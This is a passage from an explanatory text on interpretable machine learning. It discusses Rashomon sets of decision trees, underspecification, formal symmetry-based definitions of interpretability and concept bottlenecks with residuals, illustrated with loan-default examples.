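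These questions can be much harder to answer for ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines this problem. For a small, fixed number of decision trees, a computer can quickly find a set of features that settles the prediction and contains no unnecessary feature. But the work grows steeply with the number of trees. Three trees with eight leaves each have at most 512 combinations of leaves, while a hundred such trees have up to 8¹⁰⁰.

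Ensembles of weighted sums are harder to work through. Even when the number of sums is fixed, finding the smallest set of features that determines a prediction can be as hard as it is for a neural network, since a vote among several weighted sums is in effect a small neural network. A lender who combines a few readable formulas this way can't assume that the combination will be easy to explain.

These results apply to computers and worst cases. A person can answer any of the four questions about the small tree above in about a minute, including the one that is hard for trees in general. Barceló and colleagues don't claim their definition is the right one, and they acknowledge that its result depends on which questions one picks.

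### The model, its user and the task

The same model can be a white box for one person or task but not for another. When Piltaver and colleagues asked people to classify a case with a tree, experts were right 99% of the time and students nearly as often. When the task was to discover something unusual from the tree, experts were right 89% of the time and students only 64%. People found the visible apartment model easier to predict than the hidden one, but they were worse at catching a bad price with it.

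The model still limits what its users can do. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people with worksheets couldn't reliably tell how a network with three hidden units would respond to a small change. The networks that companies use are much larger.

A developer should name the model's users and purpose, and also report how well those users do the task. For example, a lender could make a claim that others can check, such as "Our loan officers score 95 of 100 applicants correctly with this card, in under two minutes each." That result does not show whether the officers would notice a bad score, so the lender would have to test that separately and include some unusual applicants.

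## Does the training process have to be transparent too?

A loan officer can use the points card without knowing how the lender arrived at the points. But Lipton counts algorithmic transparency as one of his three kinds of transparency, and Fujimaki's demand for a transparent "ML process" could mean the same thing. People who ask for transparent training may want a mathematical understanding of the algorithm, proof that its result is the best in the model class, or a record that lets others repeat the work. A training process can offer one of these without the others.

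### Knowledge, proof and records

Logistic regression does well on all three. Its bowl-shaped loss normally has a single lowest point. It is also easy to prove that training has reached that point. The slope is zero only at the bottom of the bowl, so an auditor who finds a slope of zero knows that no other weights fit the training data better. Anyone who has the same data and defines the features the same way will get the same weights.

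The loss of a neural network has many valleys. A slope of zero shows at most that training has reached the bottom of one, and another may be deeper. Which valley training reaches depends partly on the random seed, a number that fixes the computer's random choices, such as the starting weights. Lipton adds that the training methods for these networks have proved powerful, but that nobody can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

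Decision trees come somewhere in between, and it matters a great deal how the developer trains them:

| | Do we understand the algorithm? | Is there proof that the result is best? | What do others need to repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | Yes, from the slope | Data and preprocessing |
| Greedy tree | Each step, but not how far the result falls short | No | The same, plus the rules for stopping and breaking ties |
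| Provably optimal tree | Yes | Yes, for the chosen penalty and depth | The same, though several trees may tie |
| Neural network | Only partly | No | The same, plus the random seed and the rounding of numbers |

For certification, Winter and colleagues require a correct and clearly implemented algorithm whose models meet a minimum performance in a statistically significant way. Training doesn't have to be exactly repeatable. Ten runs could produce ten different networks, and the auditor would be satisfied if all ten met the minimum.

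### What a greedy tree can miss

The borrowers who default when their instalments don't match their income make a good test of what proof adds. This pattern is an exclusive-or: exactly one of two conditions must hold. Suppose there are 100 such borrowers, and the lender also knows who has a late payment on record:

| Income | Instalments | Borrowers | Defaults | With a late payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
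| Salaried | Monthly | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| Salaried | Seasonal | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Seasonal | Monthly | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Seasonal | Seasonal | 25 | 0 | 10 |

A greedy algorithm compares the three possible first questions. Income splits the borrowers into two groups of 50, each with 25 defaults, so a tree that uses only income gets 50 borrowers wrong. Instalments give the same result. Of the 50 borrowers with a late payment, 30 defaulted, compared with 20 of the other 50, so a tree that uses only late payments makes 20 + 20 = 40 errors. The algorithm therefore starts with late payments.

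The greedy tree can't make up for its first split at the second level. Among borrowers with a late payment, 15 of the 25 salaried people defaulted and so did 15 of the 25 seasonal workers, so splitting on income doesn't improve the predictions. Splitting on instalments doesn't help either, and neither split helps among borrowers without a late payment. The greedy tree of depth two still gets 40 borrowers wrong, while a tree that splits on income and then instalments gets none wrong. With a third level, the greedy tree can also reach zero errors, but it needs eight leaves instead of four. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* notes that, in general, greedy trees can be arbitrarily larger than optimal ones.

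A certificate of optimality rules out this kind of failure, but it applies only to the score that training minimized. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) shows a case in which the provably best tree by that score was a single leaf that gave everyone the same prediction. A tree with six leaves was best by balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight even when one is rare.

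A certificate also doesn't show that the best model is the only good one. In the example, a tree that tests instalments first and income second is perfect too. The two trees make identical predictions, so the choice between them hardly matters. Usually, though, there are many nearly perfect trees, and their predictions differ.

### The Rashomon set

Xin and colleagues define the Rashomon set for decision trees as

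R(ε) = all permitted trees t with score(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × score(t*)

Here t* is the best tree, the score is the penalized error rate that training minimizes, and ε is the margin the developer will tolerate. The two trees from the section on training scored 0.22 with five leaves and 0.23 with eight. If 0.22 is the best possible score and ε is 0.05, the limit is 1.05 × 0.22 = 0.231, so both trees belong to the set, even though they might use entirely different features.

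The Rashomon effect is named after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The statistician Breiman (2001) used the name to describe how many different models often have about the same error. If a researcher wants to predict something from five of 30 variables, there are about 140,000 sets of five to choose from, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gave three equations as an illustration. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, with a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. Each equation would give a reader a different idea of which variables matter.

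In Breiman's experiments, removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, counts this existence of many good models among Breiman's key arguments against statisticians who read a fitted formula as a description of how the data arose. His argument was that they can't determine which of the good models is the true one.

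Breiman tells a story to show how easily people understand trees, but it also illustrates the danger. He had studied delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed the state's judges a large decision tree. One of its questions separated District N, where cases took longer. On the way out he heard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The delays there may well have been real. But trees change a lot when a little data is missing, so another tree with the same accuracy might not have included District N, and the judge might have blamed something else.

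Breiman suggested averaging many competing models, which can improve accuracy as well as stability. This is an awkward solution for a white box, because people then have to follow the whole collection.

### Equal on the test, different in use

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the good models can differ in how they behave once the data change, as well as in how people interpret them. The problem therefore matters even to a lender interested only in prediction. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Training then picks one of them more or less arbitrarily.

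One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two parameters that anyone can understand: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.3 per day both when β = 1.3 and D = 1 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10, so the first weeks of data fit both equally well. But about 3% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 40% in the second. (These numbers are only illustrative, but D'Amour and colleagues found forecasts whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude.) The forecast depended on the value of D at which training started. The model is a white box by almost any standard, and the algorithm that fitted it is well understood too. The problem was missing information, such as how long real patients stay infectious.

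The same thing happened with real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants occur in clusters that are nearly always inherited together, so each model used a different variant from each cluster. All 1,000 did about equally well on British test subjects. Their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and a model's rank on the British test was only weakly correlated with its rank on the other test (0.135).

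They also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary photographs the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Language models similarly varied in their use of gender stereotypes. The models scored how similar sentences about "a woman" or "a man" were to sentences about various professions. The correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seeds.

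This is a problem for the certification rule that accepts any network above a minimum performance, because ten networks could all pass and still differ in a way that matters to users. D'Amour and colleagues recommend explicitly testing the finished model for each behaviour the application requires, for example on images from a new type of camera or on each group of patients separately.

### Listing every good tree

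For small decision trees, researchers can now examine the whole Rashomon set instead of sampling a few members. Xin and colleagues published TreeFARMS, the first method to list the entire set. It runs the optimal-tree algorithm GOSDT to find the best score and multiplies that score by 1 + ε to set a limit. It then searches again, discarding trees only when it can prove that they exceed the limit. It switches off two of GOSDT's shortcuts because they could discard trees nearly as good as the best. To save memory, it stores subtrees with the same score together.

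On the Monk 2 dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees within 10% of the best score in 46 seconds. In the same time, a standard method for sampling trees found 488 distinct ones. Other methods, which retrained on many subsets of the data, found around 20,000. Most of the trees from the sampling and retraining methods weren't within 10% of the best score. So a developer who retrains a few hundred times and keeps getting similar trees has seen very little of the range of good trees.

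With the full list of good trees, a developer can check which findings hold in all of them. Xin and colleagues calculated each feature's lowest and highest importance across the set. In survey data on who would accept a coupon for a bar, the features recording how often people already went to bars were the most important in every good tree. In the COMPAS data, features based on prior offences were very important in some good trees, but their importance varied widely. Someone who saw only the best tree couldn't have known that the two datasets differed in this way.

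The list also lets people choose a tree for reasons that are hard to put into a formula. A lender might look for one that doesn't use age, or one that treats two groups of applicants similarly, and would know that this choice had barely worsened the score. But the list can be far too long for anyone to browse. The COMPAS data yield about 10¹² trees at one setting with a margin of 15%.

SORTD, the 2025 method from *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, lists trees from best to worst, so the user can stop after the first thousand and know that no better ones remain. It is also up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) gave up the guarantee of a complete list to gain more speed. PRAXIS quickly estimates how good a tree each question could lead to, and drops the question if the estimate is over the limit. On a dataset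 with 472 yes-or-no features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTD took about 34 hours. On every dataset where they could compare it with the complete list, PRAXIS found more than 98% of the trees on average.

All three methods need yes-or-no features, so developers usually reduce a number such as income to a few thresholds before the search. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) made it practical to consider every threshold on many datasets. It showed that using only a few can hide good trees, important features and people for whom the good trees disagree. Such disagreement matters to a lender, because one tree may reject an applicant whom an equally good tree accepts. On the Adult dataset, which has over 27,000 possible thresholds, the exact version took about 39 hours. An approximate version took less than five minutes and found essentially the same set of trees.

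### Is a transparent history necessary?

There is a good case that people can judge a finished model without knowing its history. A panel chose the points in CHADS₂, so there is no training algorithm to understand, yet any doctor can follow the score. The loan formula would work the same way, and be just as accurate on new applicants, wherever its numbers came from. The tests that D'Amour and colleagues recommend also require only the model itself. Under the definition of a white box used here, which concerns the route from input to output, I see no reason to require transparent training.

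The argument for requiring transparent training is that people need to do more with a model than follow how it works. A lender that retrains every month needs some assurance about next month's model, which Lipton gives as the benefit of a unique solution. If the lender's tree changed completely every month, each version would be readable, but loan officers would have to keep relearning it, and an applicant who had paid off debts on the lender's advice might find that the new tree no longer used debt. The Rashomon set offers some assurance, because Xin and colleagues prove that if a lender removes a share s of its records, the new best tree is already in the old set, provided that the set's margin ε is at least 2s divided by the old best score. With a score of 0.22 and 1% of records removed, a margin of about 9% is enough.

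Auditors also need the record to find errors that can't be seen in the finished formula. If a developer duplicates the records of some rare defaulters to balance the data before splitting off a test set, the same people can end up in both the training and test sets, and the reported accuracy will be too high. Winter and colleagues warn that such errors are often difficult to detect afterwards. Rudin argues more broadly that anyone who trusts a medical model also has to trust the database, including its completeness and how it was processed. She cites a network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient.

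Scientists need more than the record, because they want to draw conclusions about the world from the model. Repeating the training on the same data would give the Colorado judges the same tree and the same suspicion about District N. They would also have to know whether other good trees raised the same suspicion.

Proof of optimality is the easiest of the three to do without. Heile, McTavish and colleagues compared PRAXIS with an exact solver on up to 50 versions of their datasets. When they allowed PRAXIS a 3% margin, the best tree it found had exactly the optimal score every time. They could only establish this because the exact solver existed.

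Choosing from a Rashomon set makes the record more important. Among 100 million trees of nearly equal accuracy, a lender can probably find one that appears to justify a policy it had already decided on, and that tree will look no different from one chosen in good faith. The lender should write down what it is looking for before it searches the set, and report how many other trees met the same criteria.

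## Can the requirements be stated as mathematics?

The requirements described so far leave a lot to judgement. A lender and an auditor could disagree about whether the form of a points card is simple enough. Pietro Barbiero, a researcher at IBM, and his co-authors have tried to replace such judgements with conditions that a computer can check. Kevin Murphy, who writes textbooks on machine learning, stated in 2023 that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. Barbiero's group replies that a definition can be mathematical and still depend on the user, as long as it includes the user.

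### Two routes to the same prediction

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, start with the idea that a user should be able to predict the model's output. Suppose a lender's software predicts default for anyone with at least two of three warning signs: late payments, high debt and a recent move. It stores an applicant with the first two as (1, 1, 0). There are two ways to get from these numbers to a prediction in plain words:

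| | Applicant | | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | (1, 1, 0) | → model → | 1 |
| | ↓ translate | | ↓ translate |
| Clerk | late payments, high debt, no recent move | → clerk's own reasoning → | default |

The clerk can run the model and translate its answer, or translate the applicant's data and work out the answer unaided. If both routes give the same result for every possible applicant, mathematicians say the diagram commutes. Barbiero and colleagues call this condition inference equivariance. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), which sets out an earlier version of the theory, also counts a model as partly interpretable if the diagram commutes for only some inputs.

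Three yes-or-no features give eight possible applicants, so a clerk could check them all. Each further feature doubles the number. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need some 40 trillion years. (Barbiero and colleagues say this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is an exaggeration, since the usual estimate is about 10⁸⁰, but the check is just as hopeless.)

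To make the check feasible, they require a smaller summary Z that keeps everything in the input X that matters for the output Y. This is written I(Y; X | Z) = 0, which means that X adds no information about Y once Z is known. If ten yes-or-no concepts are enough for Z, the user has 1,024 cases to check. Checking them covers only the step from concepts to output, so the network that computes the concepts from pixels could still be wrong.

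The translation can also be wrong. Suppose a network reads scanned applications and predicts default if it finds late payments or high debt. If its developer has swapped the labels of the two concepts, the clerk will still predict every output correctly, because "or" works the same in either order. But the lender will advise some applicants to pay off debts they don't have. The January 2026 paper therefore requires translations to preserve concepts, meaning that a word and its translation must refer to the same objects, as "black" and "noir" do. The 2025 version gives a similar example of swapped meanings and concludes that finding the right translation takes extra information, such as labelled examples.

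The last condition concerns how the model computes its output. Take the borrowers who default when their instalments don't match their income. Let x₁ be 1 for seasonal income and x₂ be 1 for seasonal instalments, and suppose the model is

log-odds = 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 8x₁x₂ − 2

The log-odds are −2 when income and instalments match and 2 when they don't. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a student who can reason only with weighted sums. In any weighted sum, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as those for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Here the totals are −4 and 4, so no weighted sum can reproduce the model. A researcher who can also use the term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) can reproduce it exactly by substituting that term for x₁x₂. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

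Barbiero and colleagues regard correct prediction as "essential (but not enough)", because people can predict a model's outputs without understanding how it behaves inside. The student, for instance, could memorize four outputs. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025) illustrates what else understanding might require. A user who understands a formula should be able to change one of its constants and still work out the result.

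### The Standard Interpretable Model

In June 2026, Barbiero and colleagues published a revised theory, the Standard Interpretable Model. It no longer includes the prediction test. Instead, they describe a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary, a way of scoring how well each word applies to an object, and limited time. For this user, they adopt three premises about an interpretable model:

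- The model and the user mean the same thing by each concept.
- The output depends only on those concepts.
- The model combines the concepts in a way the user can handle.

Each premise can be stated as a symmetry, which is a statement about what stays the same when something else changes. For example, the absolute value |z| stays the same when z changes sign. Each symmetry gives a constraint, a quantity that is zero when the model satisfies the premise and can be measured when it doesn't.

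For shared meaning, only the order of the scores counts. Whenever a change to an object raises the user's score for a concept, it must raise the model's score too. Here are some invented scores for the severity of bone spurs in three X-rays:

| X-ray | Radiologist | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Model B is closer to the radiologist's numbers, with an average error of 0.4 compared with about 1.5 for model A. But it puts the last two X-rays in the wrong order, so it violates the constraint, which model A satisfies. Barbiero and colleagues found the same pattern in a small experiment, where the network trained to match human scores had the lowest average error but put the most pairs in the wrong order.

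For the second premise, any change that leaves all the concepts alone must leave the output alone. The constraint compares gradients, which give the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Suppose a lender's score is 3 × (debt ratio) + 4 × (a data broker's anonymous score), and only the debt ratio is in the user's vocabulary. The gradient is (3, 4), with a squared length of 9 + 16 = 25. The debt ratio accounts for 9/25 of this, so the violation is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. With several outputs and concepts, the formula is

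violation = 1 − ‖Q_cᵀQ_f‖² / rank(∇f)

where the columns of Q_c and Q_f are perpendicular unit vectors that span the gradients of the concepts and the outputs. The exact number depends on the units of the inputs, so 0.64 would change if the broker rescaled its score. A violation of zero means the same in any units.

### Describing a form by what leaves it unchanged

The third premise needs a mathematical description of the functions a user can handle. Barbiero and colleagues describe a family of functions by a transformation that leaves its members unchanged. For straight lines, the transformation replaces the value at c with the average of the values at equal distances on either side:

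½ × [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

Take the line f(c) = 2c + 1 at c = 3, where its value is 7. With δ = 1, the values on either side are 5 and 9, which average 7. For the square f(c) = c², the value at 3 is 9, but the values on either side are 4 and 16, which average 10. With δ = 2 they are 1 and 25, which average 13. The average is too high by 1 in one case and 4 in the other, or δ² each time, because

½ × [(c + δ)² + (c − δ)²] = c² + δ²

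There are infinitely many values of δ to check, so the constraint uses the limit as δ approaches zero. The function's second derivative must be zero. It is zero for any line and 2 for the square function.

Other transformations describe other families:

| Transformation | Functions it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|
| Average the values on either side | Weighted sums |
| Shift one particular concept | Functions that ignore that concept |
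| Shift the concepts within a region whose boundaries the user has fixed | Functions with one value per region, as in a decision tree |
| Reverse the sign of every concept | Functions such as c² and \|c\| |

The result depends on which output the developer tests. In the loan model, the log-odds rise in a straight line with the number of late payments, but the probabilities don't. For an applicant with high debt and a recent move, the risk is 50% with two late payments, 69% with three and 83% with four. If the probabilities rose in a straight line, the risk with three would be about 67%, the average of 50% and 83%.

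Barbiero and colleagues say that this premise covers Lipton's simulatability and decomposability. The averaging test alone doesn't, because a weighted sum of 2,000 features passes it as easily as a weighted sum of three. Barbiero and colleagues intend the premise to exclude such models, and give a rule with a thousand conditions as an example of something no one can follow. But the sparsity condition in the table only removes concepts that the developer has picked out, so someone still has to decide how many concepts the user can manage.

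### Penalties and built-in constraints

A developer can enforce the constraints by adding them to the loss:

prediction loss + λ₁ × (pairs in the wrong order) + λ₂ × (dependence on anything but the concepts) + λ₃ × (departure from the chosen form)

The weights λ rise during training if the model keeps violating a constraint. This method works with any type of network, but the model may satisfy the constraints only roughly, and only near the training data. In one experiment, Barbiero and colleagues penalized a network at a single point for depending on anything but its concept. After about 1,000 rounds of training, the network met the constraint at that point, but its output still depended on other things at other points.

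The alternative is to build the constraints into the model, so that it can't violate them with any weights. The developer makes the output depend only on the concepts by passing nothing else to the final function, and fixes the function's form by solving the constraint as an equation. For example, if the second derivative must be zero, the function must have the form θ₁c + θ₀, so training only sets the slope θ₁ and the intercept θ₀. In the same experiment, a network built this way met the constraint everywhere.

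Shared meaning is much harder to build in. The proposed method takes pairs of objects that the user has ranked and looks for a direction in the network's internal values along which the score rises by 1 from the lower object to the higher one. The proof covers only training pairs whose differences are linearly independent, meaning no difference is a combination of the others. If a network describes each X-ray with 512 numbers, at most 512 differences can be independent, so the proof can't cover every pair among thousands of ranked X-rays. It also doesn't apply to new patients. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method builds in shared meaning and that doing so efficiently at scale is an open problem.

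An ordinary concept bottleneck combines the two approaches. Its concept loss is a penalty that encourages shared meaning, and the bottleneck guarantees that the output depends only on the concept values.

### How much information do the restrictions remove?

Each restriction can remove information that would have helped the prediction. Let Z be the full input, C the concepts, Ŷ the prediction and Y the true outcome. The mutual information I(Y; C) is the number of bits by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Since the model computes C from Z, anyone who knows Z also knows C, and so

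I(Y; Z) = I(Y; C, Z) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; Z | C)

The last term can't be negative, because extra information never increases uncertainty on average. I(Y; C) is therefore at most I(Y; Z). The model computes Ŷ from C, so the same argument applies again:

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

The 100 borrowers from the section on training show how both steps can lose information. Half of them defaulted, so there is one bit of uncertainty about each, and income and instalments together remove all of it:

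| Concepts | Form | I(Y; Z) | I(Y; C) | I(Y; Ŷ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and instalments | Any | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Income and instalments | Weighted sum | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Late payments only | Any | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In the second row, the concepts are sufficient but the form is wrong. The best-fitting logistic regression gives every borrower a 50% risk, because neither feature helps on its own. In the third row, almost all the information is lost before it reaches the final function. A developer should change the form in the second row's case and look for better concepts in the third's.

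A model's predictions can preserve all the information about the outcome and still be inaccurate. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers with zero, one and two late payments cost the lender $0, $100 and $400. The best straight line predicts about −$33, $167 and $367. All three predictions are wrong, but each is different, so someone who knew the pattern could work out the true loss from the prediction. I(Y; Ŷ) therefore equals I(Y; C). This example shows that a linear model can sometimes extract all the information when the outcome depends on the square of a concept, although Barbiero and colleagues say it can't. The inequality is still correct, but it doesn't fully measure how much accuracy a model loses when its form is restricted.

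### Recovering the accuracy with a residual

A residual can make up for both kinds of loss. In its simplest form, the model is

output = F(concepts) + r(full input)

where F is the interpretable part and r, the residual, can be any neural network. Because r sees the full input, the sum can in principle be as accurate as any black box.

If a developer trains F and the residual together, the residual can learn to predict what F could have predicted from the concepts. Suppose a loan will cost the lender $420, and the best estimate from the concepts alone is $300. A flexible residual may quickly learn to predict the whole $420 while F still predicts $0. The combined error is then zero, so training no longer changes F.

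Barbiero and colleagues prevent this with a condition called isolation. F trains on its own loss and learns to predict $300. The residual receives that prediction as a fixed number and learns the missing $120. A stop-gradient operation keeps the residual's errors from affecting F. If the developer switches the residual off after training, the remaining model is exactly the one that training without a residual would have produced. In small language models that Barbiero and colleagues trained, an isolated residual closed most of the gap with an ordinary model.

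They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". They also propose a second condition, consistency, which requires the full model's output to change exactly as F's does when a concept is corrected. For example, if a clerk corrects an applicant's late payments from three to two and F's log-odds fall by 0.8, the full model's log-odds must also fall by 0.8. A residual that is added to F and depends only on the raw input meets this condition automatically.

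It isn't obvious that consistency is desirable. If a radiologist tells a model that an X-ray shows no bone spur, the residual may still contain traces of the supposed spur. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore let the correction change the residual. (Two of them also worked on the June theory.) Their model learns how concepts and residual values vary together. For one concept and one residual value,

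new residual average = old average + (covariance / concept's variance) × (change in concept)

With an old average of 1, a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, a correction that moves the concept's log-odds from 2 to −2 gives a new average of 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1. Updating the average this way is probably closer to how a doctor would think, but it breaks the rule that the residual's contribution must not respond to corrections, so a user can't work out the effect of a correction from F alone.

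### Is a model with a residual still interpretable?

By the second premise, it isn't. The lender's score of 3 × (debt ratio) + 4 × (broker's score) is a model of this kind, with the debt ratio as the concept and the broker's score as the residual. Its violation is 0.64 regardless of how the lender trained it. Isolation protects the first term, but the lender still uses both terms to make decisions.

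Barbiero and colleagues apply the second symmetry inconsistently. They say that most models with a residual break it, yet they list their own as satisfying it. Their justification seems to be that users can always switch the residual off and recover a fully interpretable model. This is an advantage over joint training, and it lets an auditor see how far each prediction departs from the interpretable one. But switching the residual off also removes the accuracy it added. The theory shows that an accurate model can contain an interpretable one, but not that the accurate model is itself interpretable.

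Debot and Marra (2025) are stricter in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, although Marra also co-wrote the June theory. They hold that residuals, which they call sidechannels, are never interpretable, and that a model with one is only partly interpretable, depending on how much the model relies on the residual. They measure this reliance by the share of predictions that stay the same when the residual is switched off. If 600 of a lender's 1,000 decisions stay the same, the score is 60%.

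Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their residuals, sometimes even when the concepts were sufficient. One reason is that a residual can make up for a formula that is too simple. With the mismatched instalments, for example, it can encode "seasonal income but monthly instalments" and the reverse, and a weighted sum can then predict default perfectly. So a readable final formula may depend on a residual that encodes combinations of concepts the formula can't express.

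Developers can discourage a model from relying on its residual. Debot and Marra add a penalty for predictions that change when the residual is turned off. In one linear model trained on photographs of celebrities, the penalty moved the largest weights from unnamed values to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a simpler method, which drops the whole residual at random during training so that the model learns to use its concepts first. But some tasks need a residual. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that removing it sharply reduced a language model's abilities.

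### Who supplies the user's scores?

The theory takes the user's concept scores as given. Marcou and colleagues note that in practice these scores come from annotators, experts or automated systems. Automated scores are the cheapest, but the redness test showed that vision-language models can't always rank pictures consistently, even by colour.

Since only the order matters, an expert could compare X-rays in pairs instead of giving each a number. This avoids arguments over whether a bone spur deserves a 2 or a 3, but putting 100 X-rays in order takes about 525 comparisons even with an efficient method, and ten concepts would take over 5,000. If two radiologists rank the same pair differently, no model can match both rankings, and the theory doesn't determine whose ranking counts.

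The developer also has to know which functions the user can handle, and the January paper takes this as given too. So the mathematics can show that a model suits a student who reasons in weighted sums, but not that any actual student reasons that way.

### Does a formal pass mean that people understand the model?

A model can pass all three tests and still mislead its users. Suppose a radiologist records only whether a bone spur is present, and a network scores two X-rays without a spur at 0.1 and 0.2 and two with a spur at 0.8 and 0.9. The order is right, because both X-rays with spurs score higher than both without. If the predicted severity is 10 times the score, the prediction depends only on the concept and is linear. Yet the two patients without spurs get severities of 1 and 2, for reasons the radiologist can't see. This is called leakage, and the three symmetries allow it because they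 don't constrain the size of the gaps between scores.

Barbiero and colleagues argue that once someone has chosen the premises, checking whether a model satisfies them is a mathematical matter that requires no user study. User studies are still needed to find out whether the premises suit the actual users, and whether those users can predict the model's behaviour on new cases. They also say it is unclear whether their three premises are complete.

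This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves much of the original problem for people to solve. The small logistic regressions that Slack and colleagues tested would have passed the averaging test on their log-odds, yet most participants got at least one of the two questions about them wrong. A developer who assumes that loan officers can reason with weighted sums should test that assumption before relying on a proof based on it.

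## How does white-box work differ from black-box practice, step by step?

Suppose a lender has a table of past borrowers and asks two teams to predict default. One team builds an additive model, with a separate curve for each feature. The other builds a large ensemble of boosted trees and explains its predictions afterwards. Both teams clean the same records and hold back some borrowers for testing. The two approaches differ mostly in how early people can see what the model has learned and what they can do if they don't like it.

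| Stage | White-box team | Black-box team |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Agrees who must follow the model, and what rules it must obey | Agrees on a performance target |
| Features | Keeps inputs that users recognise | Keeps whatever improves predictions |
| Model class | Additive model, small tree or points card | Boosted trees, random forest or neural network |
| Training | Fits, reads the result, changes a constraint, fits again | Fits many versions and keeps the most accurate |
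| Checking | Reads every curve, then tests | Tests, and probes selected cases |
| Explaining | Reads off the terms | Runs a separate method |
| Correcting | Edits a curve or adds a constraint | Changes the data or features and retrains |
| Documenting | Records the model and its edits | Also justifies the choice and tests the explanations |
| Monitoring | Compares new curves with old ones | Watches inputs, predictions and errors |

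These are only tendencies, since a careful black-box team also discusses its features with loan officers, and a white-box team in a hurry may never show its curves to anyone.

### Before and during training

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners, mostly data scientists and machine learning engineers, at 20 companies. They recruited through acquaintances and referrals and looked for people who had dealt with interpretability problems, so the interviews probably overstate how much attention a typical company gives the subject.

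They sorted the people involved into builders, breakers and consumers. Builders design and test the model. Breakers, such as doctors, product managers and auditors, know the field or the law and look for faults. Consumers use the predictions. Many builders consulted breakers before building a model. One interviewee in finance went through the list of variables with the client's staff and asked which ones they thought applied. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors wrote a "model white paper" together, which explained every feature and why using it posed no legal risk.

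A white-box team can't easily skip meeting with loan officers before training, because it needs them to say which inputs they recognise and whether a higher income should ever raise the predicted risk. A black-box team can start training immediately, which saves the loan officers' time at first, but it will probably need some of that time later to judge whether the explanations of the model's predictions make sense.

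During training, the white-box team alternates between fitting the model and reading it. Rudin worked this way to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text trouble tickets and accounting records from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. By reading the models, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. This work takes someone who knows both the algorithms and the data. Rudin complained in 2018 that researchers learn deep learning but not interpretable methods, and that standard software did little to help.

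The black-box team spends more of its effort comparing versions. Hong and colleagues found that builders considered this comparison essential but had no established method for it beyond performance measures.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of what checking a model can reveal. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a medical project wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset, a network assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

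The researchers were also testing a system that learned rules. It was less accurate, but people could read what it had learned. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract, reports that the system learned an unexpected rule that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. The doctors on the project said this was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma so dangerous that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care was effective enough that these patients died less often than others.

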